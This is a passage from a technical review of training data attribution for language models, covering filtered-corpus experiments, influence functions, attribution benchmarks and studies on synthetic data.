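If a phrase starts at −12 nats, peaks at −8 and falls back to −11, the model has kept a quarter of the gain.

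Each exposure raised the probability of the phrases within a few steps. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for conclusions that combined several sentences. These gains then faded, losing about the same share each time the number of steps since the peak doubled. Repeating identical text produced larger gains than paraphrasing but also faster forgetting, so the two conditions were at similar levels by step 2,000. Chang and colleagues suggest that models fail to learn rare facts because the gain from one exposure disappears before the next. This fits their results, but they did not test it on real facts.

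The experiment also helps separate two explanations for the timing effects that Lesci and colleagues found in the Pythia models. Later OLMo checkpoints forgot duplicated passages more slowly than earlier ones. When the team used the same learning rate for all checkpoints, this difference disappeared. That suggests the forgetting slowed because the learning rate fell, rather than because of how much the model had already learned.

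This experiment compares the model with its own state before the first exposure, rather than with a second run. This is reasonable for invented facts, since no other training text states them. But the probability of a phrase can also drift as the model learns from ordinary text, and repeating the same steps without the passages would measure this drift.

### Removing a grammatical construction

Models can also learn from text that doesn't contain the thing they are learning. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) borrows the distinction between direct and indirect evidence from research on how people acquire language. Direct evidence for a construction consists of examples of it, while indirect evidence consists of other sentences from which a learner could infer that the construction is grammatical. If researchers remove the direct evidence and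 retrain the model, whatever it still knows about the construction must come from indirect evidence.

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) applied this method to phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" precedes a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, about 0.02% of its sentences. A model passed a test item only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without these examples scored 47%.

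The search for examples could have missed some, so the researchers tested whether a few missed examples could explain the result. They replaced 300 of the examples with phrases in an ungrammatical order, and the models did not learn that order well. In another test, they replaced all the examples with phrases like "five beautiful a days". The resulting models scored 37% on that construction, despite having seen it often, and about 43% on the real one, which they had never seen.

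The models seem to learn this from more common constructions. When Misra and Mahowald also removed phrases that treat a quantity as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", the models assigned the unseen construction a much lower probability. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although they look more like the construction. Removing a larger amount of random text had a smaller effect than removing the quantity phrases. Removing related phrases also mattered much less when the corpus still contained examples of the construction itself, so here too one source of evidence made up for the loss of another.

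In *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained 160 models of two architectures to test 15 grammatical phenomena in this way. For instance, they removed sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase and tested whether the models still preferred "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear". Removing the direct evidence had little effect on such judgements. Because the filtering removes the tested constructions from the training data, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which presents the same method, concludes that models generalise beyond what they have seen.

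That guarantee depends on the filters. Patil and colleagues deliberately made their filters too broad, but relied on software that analyses sentence structure. *Under the Influence* (2026) first tried similar filters for two phenomena, but manual checks showed that some missed many examples and that the software became less accurate over long distances in a sentence. The paper switched to matching the words themselves, which removes more text than necessary.

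Filtering of this kind shows that indirect evidence exists but doesn't identify the sentences that provide it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for these sentences using influence functions. For each of the same 15 phenomena, they set aside the direct examples, selected the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained without them from the same starting weights and in the same data order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

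Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon and in all five models tested. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but by only 0.3 on the others.

In five cases, Dai and colleagues could remove an equal number of direct examples, and doing so did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. They point out that many direct examples remained in the corpus. The largest drops also tended to be for phenomena the models had barely learned in the first place. Since the selected sentences often met some of a filter's conditions, a few may have been direct examples that the filter missed.

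### How large an edit should be

A small edit makes it easier to say what changed, but the model may learn the same thing from the text that remains. A large edit is more likely to have an effect, but it also changes the mix of topics and the frequencies of many words. The edits by Nadkarni and colleagues cover a wide range:

| Edit | Documents changed | Tokens changed | Shift in token frequencies |
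|---|---|---|---|
| Replace documents with both names | 0.5–4.7% | 1.0–8.5% | 0.003–0.017 |
| Replace documents with either name | 17.3–43.7% | 28.2–53.4% | 0.047–0.096 |
| Replace documents found by search | 3.5–21.3% | 3.2–26.0% | 0.008–0.041 |
| Swap pronouns | 4.5–12.1% | 0.4–0.7% | 0.006–0.021 |

The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two texts use every token equally often and 1 if they have no tokens in common. The pronoun swaps changed less than 1% of the tokens but shifted token frequencies as much as some edits that replaced whole documents, because they all changed the same few words.

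Another problem with deletion is that it shortens the corpus, as it did in Kandpal's experiment. Misra and Mahowald restored the original number of tokens by repeating other sentences. Patil and colleagues cut all their corpora to 2.4 million lines, but the number of tokens still varied by about 4% because some filters remove longer sentences. Replacement avoids this problem, but its effect combines the loss of the old text with the addition of the new. If "Washington" replaces "Chicago" in sentences about Obama, a wrong answer may disappear because the model has lost the link to Chicago or because it has gained one to Washington.

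Researchers can correct for some side effects when they measure the outcome. After a large removal, a phrase may become less probable only because its individual words have become rarer. Misra and Mahowald therefore scored phrases relative to the frequency of their words in the edited corpus:

score = (1 / number of tokens) × log [p(phrase | preceding text) / p(phrase from word frequencies alone)]

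This corrects for the frequency of single words but not for changes in topic or style. The best available check for those is to remove an equal amount of random text, matched as closely as possible to the text of interest.

Very small edits can have measurable effects. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examined 125 edits that a group of volunteers had made to Wikipedia to promote animal welfare. In tests that included training models with and without the edited text, the edits affected what models wrote about animal welfare but not what they wrote about unrelated topics. However, the training test used fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a small set of texts. The edits make up a far larger share of such a set than of a full training corpus, so their effect on a model trained from scratch could be much weaker.

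When an edit has only a partial effect, researchers can make the edit larger and see whether the effect grows. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced 2,000 documents per exam question instead of 1,000, and the results hardly changed. The models' remaining knowledge must have come from documents that ranked even lower in the search, or from text they were trained on before the checkpoint.

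## Measuring and estimating the effect of single documents

Most of the editing experiments changed hundreds or thousands of documents at once, so they can't show whether one particular article about Obama's years in Chicago contributed to a model's answer. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare the model with one trained without the article:

leave-one-out effect of z = f(S without z, ξ) − f(S, ξ)

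Here S is the corpus, z is one document, ξ is the randomness of the training run, and f is an output such as the log-probability of "Chicago". *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces this measure to Cook and Weisberg, who proposed it for regression models in 1982. Measuring it for each of n documents takes n + 1 training runs.

### Training with and without one passage

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single document directly. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch 32 times on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. In 24 of the runs, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a sequence containing a 194-token passage. The passage was about a real person in eight of these runs, about an invented person in another eight, and made of random characters in the other eight.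 They left the batch unchanged in the remaining eight runs. Runs with the same seed had identical weights until that step.

The text around the passage was also new to the batch, so comparing a modified run with an unmodified one would mix its effect with the passage's. Speck and Shepard instead compared the two prose conditions, whose inserted sequences differed only in the passage. Fifty steps after the insertion, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other one. The difference was 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, and it had the same sign for all eight seeds. A gain of 0.04 nats raises the probability of an average token by about 4%. By the end of training, the differences were 0.010 and −0.009 nats, neither distinguishable from zero.

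The null result for the invented person is more informative than the one for the real person. For the invented person, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 0.025 nats, so it would probably have caught the original effect had it lasted. For the real person, the threshold was 0.079 nats, so the experiment could have missed an effect of the original size. It covered only one model size, one pair of prose passages and one point early in training, where Lesci and colleagues also found that little of a text's effect lasts.

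The inserted sequence still affected the weights at the end of training. The distance between a model trained with the sequence and the same model trained without it was 44% of the distance between two models trained with different seeds. But this distance was almost the same whether the sequence was prose or random characters, and the models predicted other text about equally well. The distance between two models' weights is therefore a poor measure of what a model learned from a document.

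Measuring such small effects takes many training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues could detect the effect of removing one example from a small regression task only by retraining a very large number of models. *LoRIF* (2026) tested 50 examples from a set of 1,024 short texts. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 on reduced sets, for a total of 2,550 runs.

### Deriving the influence function

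An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. The idea is to reduce the document's weight in the training objective by a small amount, calculate how the model would respond, and extrapolate to complete removal. Let J(θ) be the average loss of a model with weights θ on N documents, and L(z, θ) its loss on document z. The new objective is

J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N removes z entirely. At the minimum of this objective, the gradient is zero:

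∇J(θ) − ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

As ε changes, the minimum moves. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the speed of that movement:

dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It measures how sharply the average loss curves upwards around the minimum, and therefore how strongly the data as a whole resist a change in each direction. Multiplying by 1/N gives the estimated change in the weights, and multiplying by the gradient of the output converts this into a change in behaviour:

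estimated effect on f = (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A simple example is a model with one weight θ and a loss of ½(θ − x)² for each number x in the data. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, the Hessian is 1, and N is 4, so the influence function predicts that removing 10 will change the mean by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

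The estimate is too small because it treats the curvature as fixed. Removing one of four numbers also removes a quarter of the curvature, so the actual change is −1.5 / 0.75 = −2. With a million numbers, the same formula would be wrong by only one part in a million.

### Where the derivation fails for language models

The derivation assumes that one set of weights is best and that training has reached it. In a large neural network, many sets of weights can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Hessian H may then have no inverse, which leaves the formula undefined. Researchers therefore replace H⁻¹ with (G + λI)⁻¹, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation of H that never has negative curvature. Adding the small constant λ to the diagonal of G is known as damping.

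This always produces a number, but it isn't obvious what the number estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, removed 20 random examples one at a time from the training data of various networks. They split the gap between the influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, from extrapolating in a straight line and from solving the equations approximately, and both were small. The other three arise because the two procedures ask different things:

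- **Starting point:** retraining starts from the original initial weights, while an influence function starts from the finished model.
- **Damping:** the added constant penalises any movement away from the finished weights.
- **Unfinished training:** further training would improve an unfinished model on all its data, and an influence function leaves this improvement out.

Bae and colleagues describe what influence functions do estimate as the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the finished model, with weights θ_s, it finds the weights that minimise

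change in predictions on the training data − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

In other words, it makes the model worse at predicting z while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. The table shows rank correlations between influence estimates and three measured effects, for networks trained to recognise handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Response function |
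|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

In a two-layer language model, unfinished training accounted for the largest part of the gap.

Bae and colleagues argue that the response function is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for explaining how a model acquired a behaviour. For the Chicago article, it estimates what would happen if someone made the finished model worse at predicting that article while changing little else. A model trained without the article might have learned the same link from a later one, which the estimate doesn't account for.

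### Making the calculation affordable

Even for GPT-2, the full Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. It builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion. The approximation let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters.

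TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses the gradients instead. It multiplies each one by a random matrix, which shrinks it from millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are to one another. It then treats the model as a logistic regression on the compressed gradients, written φ:

score of z for query q = φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ_z × (1 − p_z)

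Φ contains the compressed gradients of all the documents, and p_z is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens in z. The matrix to invert now has only a few thousand rows.

Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, don't need gradients. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which documents each subset contained:

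f(S′) ≈ w₀ + Σ w_i × (1 if document i is in S′, 0 if not)

The weight w_i is document i's score. Estimating these weights takes many training runs, so researchers now often retrain on random subsets to test methods that need less compute. They add up a method's scores for the documents in each subset, and the linear datamodeling score measures how well these totals rank the outputs of the retrained models.

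A good result on this test is weak evidence that a method can estimate the effect of a single document. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) found that the score dropped significantly when each subset left out only one example. With such small changes, random variation between runs can hide the effect the method is supposed to predict.

### Following the training run

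Some methods use the whole training run instead of just the finished model. The simplest, TracIn, multiplies the gradient of the document by the gradient of the query at a series of checkpoints and adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate. A positive total means training on the document would also have improved the model on the query. However, TracIn doesn't account for how later training changes what the model learned from the document.

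Unrolling includes this. Removing z from step t shifts the weights slightly, and every later step changes the shift:

effect on query loss ≈ η_t ∇L(q)ᵀ × [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})] × ∇L(z)

Here η is the learning rate, T is the total number of steps, and each H is the Hessian for one batch. In a model with a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. After ten steps, 11% of the shift is left.

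This formula assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers train with AdamW, which also uses past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW. They then removed examples from single training steps, retrained, and calculated rank correlations between the predicted and measured effects:

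| Model and training data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error came mainly from treating each update as linear, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. Both language models had already completed their main training, so the tests covered additional training at low learning rates. The estimates would probably be less accurate for a document used early in a full training run.

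### Why exact methods can disagree

Methods for estimating a document's effect often rank documents differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that this can happen even without approximation error, the usual explanation. They used a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, which is simple enough to compute the effects exactly. Removing examples produced a different ranking from giving them extra weight, and the effects of a single gradient step were almost uncorrelated with those of training the model to a new optimum.

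The results also depend on the choice of output. Li and colleagues got significantly different rankings when they measured the loss on the correct answer rather than the model's raw score for it. For the Obama question, a researcher could measure the probability of "Chicago" or how far it exceeds that of "Honolulu", and might find different documents. An article that makes both cities more likely would rank high on the first measure but not necessarily on the second. Li and colleagues therefore recommend stating the output, the change to the data and the training procedure before comparing methods.

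### A benchmark with known sources

Another way to test attribution is to check whether it finds the documents that taught a model a fact. In some benchmarks, BM25, the word-matching method that Nadkarni and colleagues used to select documents, beats methods that use gradients. The gradient methods did better in others, such as *DATE-LM* (2025), which planted false facts by changing "Italy" to "Canada". Retraining without the ten examples they ranked highest for each entity produced fewer false answers than retraining without those chosen by simpler methods.

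These benchmarks differ in too many ways to show why. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which lets researchers change one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of invented facts. In one task, a made-up function returns the same value for every input. In the other, a rule assigns objects to one of two queues, for example suitcases with a red strap to Birch and all other suitcases to Cedar. If N documents teach a fact, a method's recall is the fraction of those documents that it ranks in its top N.

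For the functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to less than 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The team then added distractors, one-line documents that copy the wording of the test question and contain the same answer but name a different function. With these, TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero regardless of the number of documents per fact, and EK-FAC's also fell. On the sorting rules, none of the gradient methods scored above 0.32.

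BM25 did well throughout. Each function has a unique name that appears in the question and in the documents about that function but not in the distractors, and each sorting rule has its own vocabulary. BM25 can therefore find the relevant documents by matching these rare words. A question about Obama's birthplace would be harder, because his name appears in thousands of documents that don't mention where he was born.

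Yu and colleagues found two reasons for the poor results of the gradient methods. Usually only a few tokens in a document convey the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them. The standard training loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

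When p is 0.99, the factor 1 − p reduces the gradient to a hundredth of its size. By the end of training, the tokens that state a well-learned fact can have almost no effect on a document's score. The team removed this factor by using the second loss, the negative log-odds. They also averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors, the simplest gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing only the loss raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

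The correction departs from the derivation of the influence function, because the models were trained on the standard loss. A token that the finished model predicts confidently has little effect on its weights, although it may have had a strong effect earlier in training. Recall alone can't show which score is better, because a document can influence an answer without stating the fact. For example, a distractor could make the right answer more likely by teaching the model the format of the question, and ranking it highly would then be correct.

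Retraining provides better evidence for the correction. On a separate benchmark of real facts, the team removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how far accuracy fell. With the largest number of removals, switching to the new loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and combining the new loss with top-token selection increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Most of the benefit here came from the loss, and selecting the top tokens made little difference.

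### When several documents teach the same thing

Accurate leave-one-out scores can still miss a cause when documents are redundant. Suppose two articles, A and B, link Obama with Chicago. The table shows what a model would answer if either article were enough to teach it the link, and if it needed both:

| | Both articles | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Chicago | Chicago | Chicago | Honolulu |
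| Both are needed | Chicago | Honolulu | Honolulu | Honolulu |

In the first row, each article has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although removing both changes the answer. In the second row, removing either article changes the answer, so the separate effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) points out that removing a training example may barely change the model's prediction, even if it is identical to the test question, because the model has learned the pattern from other examples. The paper concludes that leave-one-out retraining should not be the standard for judging other methods.

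The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages each article's effect over every order in which the articles could be added. In the first row, whichever article is added first changes the answer, so each gets half the credit. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for a simplified model in which one example is enough to cover a group of cases. If m ≥ 2 interchangeable examples cover a group worth ρ, each has a leave-one-out value of zero and a Shapley value of ρ/m. But in the second row, whichever article is added second changes the answer, so each again gets half the credit. The Shapley value therefore can't distinguish documents that can replace each other from documents that depend on each other.

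A datamodel's scores depend on the size of the training subsets used to fit it. Suppose that either article, A or B, is enough to make the model answer "Chicago". If each subset contains a random half of the documents, A gets a weight of 0.5, because the model always answers "Chicago" with A, and without A it does so only when B is present, which is half the time. If each subset contains 90% of the documents, A's weight falls to 0.1, because B is present in 90% of the subsets that lack A.

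Researchers can also score whole sets of documents. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, measure how much more uncertain a model's prediction becomes when a set is removed. This measure favours varied sets over sets of near-copies. However, even 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs, so researchers can only search for promising sets rather than score them all. A model may learn a link as common as the one between Obama and Chicago from thousands of documents, none of which makes a difference alone.

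### Tracing a component to its training data

Researchers can also use influence functions to find which documents shaped a component inside the model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, which make "B" more likely after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. They replaced the output in the influence formula with a measure of this copying and included only the head's own weights.

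They then repeated the part of training in which these heads form, using Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the most influential sequences, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating these sequences made the heads form sooner, while random sequences had no such effect. Many of the top-ranked sequences were repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters.

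The selected sequences help explain when the heads formed, but not why the finished models had them. The heads eventually reached about the same strength whether the team had removed or duplicated the sequences, and copying ability still increased when the team ignored 95% of all sequences during the critical period. Repetition is so common in text that the models could learn the same thing from the remaining sequences, only more slowly. These results suggest that the selected sequences were not necessary for the heads to develop, although the paper describes them as necessary.

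When the induction heads changed, so did how much the models benefited from earlier context. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that these heads help models learn from a prompt. But they acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders, and repetitive text could also improve this ability through other components.

They also had a language model identify patterns in the influential sequences and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the measure of copying by about 10 to 16% across the four model sizes. For the largest model, patterns found with the smallest model produced a gain of 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns found with the largest model itself. This suggests that the repetitive structure matters more than the particular documents.

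### Reweighting and rewriting

If influence scores identify the examples behind a behaviour, deleting those examples should weaken the behaviour and giving them more weight should strengthen it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, looking at whether they declined to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. The team ranked the instruction-tuning examples by influence, changed the top or bottom 2.5%, and retrained with the same data order.

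Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. The team then kept the instructions but rewrote the responses to either decline or answer. This changed the models' behaviour much more, and in the intended direction. Rewriting the influential examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

Tests of whether the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused harmful requests showed a similar pattern. On one test, the original model scored 0.79, and deleting or upweighting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal left the score at 0.78. Rewriting the responses in those examples as refusals raised it to 0.88, compared with 0.80 when random examples were rewritten. It also lowered the model's score for handling harmless requests that look dangerous from 0.52 to 0.25. Rewriting responses to comply with harmful requests lowered the score on the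 first test to 0.33, but doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.35, so the new responses mattered far more there than the choice of examples.

These experiments support using influence scores to decide which examples to edit. They are weaker evidence about why the original model behaved as it did, because rewriting a response removes the original training signal and adds a new one. Deleting examples gives a better estimate of what they contributed, and the effect of deleting them was small. Some of the 97.5% of examples left unchanged may have taught the same behaviour.

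### What attribution is for

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use attribution to decide what to train on next. They warn against simply adding more of the documents that mattered most in the past, because a model may have nothing left to learn from those, while other documents become useful only once it has learned the basics. They propose using attribution to find general properties of useful text and testing these on new data.

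An experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a small Pythia model, illustrates the difficulty. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and isolated odd tokens. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

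Matlin and colleagues also distinguish claims that need different evidence. An influence estimate can indicate which documents contributed, under a stated change to the data. Reading those documents may suggest a property they share, but only a controlled change to that property can show whether it matters. Even if the change succeeds, it may work for a different reason from the one that motivated it. The paper reports no experiments. By the paper's own standard, its proposal would fail if rules derived from attribution did no better than less resource-intensive ways of selecting data, after counting the resources used to find the rules.

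Others want to use attribution to value data or credit the people who produced it. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses attribution methods and research on data valuation. Leave-one-out effects can be an unfair basis for credit, since two journalists who reported the same fact might each receive nothing. Shapley values would divide the credit between them, but a journalist's share would shrink whenever someone else published the same story. A developer deciding whether to drop one of the two articles needs the leave-one-out effect, even if it is zero.

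## Training on data from a process the researcher designed

The controlled changes that Matlin and colleagues call for are hard to make in a natural corpus because changing one property of the text usually changes others. For instance, facts that appear in many wordings also tend to appear many times. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing a program that generates the data and training a small model on its output.

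The program has settings, written θ, such as the number of biographies per person. It also makes random choices, such as each person's name and birthday. The researcher changes one setting, draws everything else again from the same distributions, and trains another model:

effect of setting k = E[outcome | do(θ_k = new value)] − E[outcome | do(θ_k = old value)]

Ideally, the expectation averages over many random draws and training runs. The researcher chooses θ_k, so no confounder can affect that choice. But one setting can still change several properties of the text, as in Snæbjarnarson's automata.

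### Storing a fact and retrieving it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied when a model that has memorised a biography can also answer questions about it. They used a program to generate 100,000 fictional people, each with a unique name and a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. A sixth attribute, the city where the person worked, depended only on the employer. The program wrote six sentences about each person, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), gives the number of possible biographies for each person as 50⁶ × 6!, or about 11 trillion.

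The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in the same fixed order | 41% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
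| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The architecture and the number of training steps stayed the same. With one biography per person, the model saw each biography about 540 times. With five, it saw each biography about 108 times, but still saw each fact about 540 times. The improvement must therefore come from the variety of the texts.

The model trained on one biography per person had memorised the facts. When it read the training biographies, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. To find out what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the model's internal state at various points in the biography. Accuracy for the employer was about 2% until just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the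 employer to the details that came before it (the person with this birthday and this degree works at Meta) and not to the person's name, which is all a question supplies. When the model was trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, the classifiers could identify the employer almost every time before any of the attributes had appeared.

Varied wording was enough to make the facts retrievable, but it wasn't necessary. When the researchers included questions about half of the people in the initial training, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. Adding 100,000 other people, called "celebrities", with five varied, shuffled biographies each also raised accuracy on the original people from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the original biographies hadn't changed. The researchers could measure this effect because they trained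 models with and without the celebrities. Adding Wikipedia and books instead of celebrities did not make the facts retrievable.

The result also depends on the type of model. In a masked model, like those Elazar and colleagues studied, varied wording made only two of the attributes retrievable, birth dates and subjects of study.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used similar biographies to study the effect of frequency in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). For each person, they reserved some templates for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by reciting training sentences. Because they knew the distribution of every attribute, they could also calculate the lowest possible loss for a model that had learned nothing about individuals. For example, if 200 birthplaces are equally common, that loss is log 200, or about 5.3 nats.

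The models quickly reached this loss and stayed there for a while before they began to learn about individuals. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. It was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but the models then took longer to learn about the rare ones. Changing the frequencies during training worked better than any fixed distribution the team tried. Showing a model some people more often can therefore help it start learning facts in general, which researchers would miss if they only compared common and rare facts within one model.

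During the plateau, the models were learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

### Local observations and answers in steps

A language model often answers better if it writes out intermediate steps, even though the steps add no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain this by noting that some questions connect things that rarely appear in the same text. Their example is Wikipedia, where articles on countries name the capital and articles on cities describe the climate, but an article on France may not mention the climate of Paris.

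They generated their data from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams like causal graphs with a table of probabilities for each variable. Each network had 100 variables, with values of 0 or 1, and 100 randomly placed arrows. A training text listed some of the variables with their values, such as "X42=1". The researchers varied which variables appeared together:

- **Local:** a randomly chosen variable and others near it in the network.
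- **Wrong local:** variables that are near one another in a different network, and so often have little influence on one another in this one.
- **Fully observed:** almost all the variables.

In every condition, the researchers chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables and made sure the two variables in each pair never appeared in the same text. They then asked the model for the probability of one given the other.

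Suppose that A affects B, B affects C, and A has no other connection to C. The probability of C given A is then an average over the possible values of B:

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A)

If B is 1 in 90% of cases where A is 1, and C is 1 in 80% of cases where B is 1 but only 10% where B is 0, then the probability of C being 1 when A is 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that has seen A with B and B with C has enough information to calculate this. But if it has to answer directly, it may instead give the overall frequency of C being 1, which would be 45% if B is 1 half of the time.

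To answer in steps, the model first writes a value for B, chosen at random according to the probabilities it has learned, and then gives a probability for C. About nine times out of ten it writes B = 1 and answers 80%, and otherwise it writes B = 0 and answers 10%. The average over many attempts is 73%. Prystawski and colleagues averaged ten attempts. With one or two, the answers in steps varied so much that they were less accurate than direct ones.

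The paper also proves a version of this result for variables in a chain, where each training text contains two neighbours. The proof adds a term to the training loss that pulls predictions towards giving all k values equal probability. For variables that never appear together, nothing counteracts that pull, so the direct answer is 1/k. Under a symmetry condition on the probabilities, the average answer in steps is

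λ × true probability + (1 − λ) × 1/k

where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.6, the error is 40% of that of the direct answer. Real models did not behave exactly like this. When their predictions failed, they tended towards the overall frequency of each value, which the theorem doesn't explain.

Intermediate steps made answers about the withheld pairs more accurate when the training texts were local. They made little difference when the texts contained nearly all the variables. Models trained on the wrong neighbourhoods had not learned reliable probabilities to combine. Irrelevant steps did not help. The locally trained models could also choose useful steps themselves. In 70% of cases, the variables they wrote down accounted for the whole connection between the two variables in the question, compared with 34% for models trained on the wrong neighbourhoods.

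Models trained on local texts didn't need steps for variables that appeared together in those texts. Their direct answers about these variables had a mean squared error of at most 0.004, compared with more than 0.05 after training on the wrong neighbourhoods. Local training also needed less data. Models trained on full texts needed about 650 million tokens for their direct answers to become as accurate as answers in steps were after about 200 million tokens of local text, even when the full texts included the withheld pairs.

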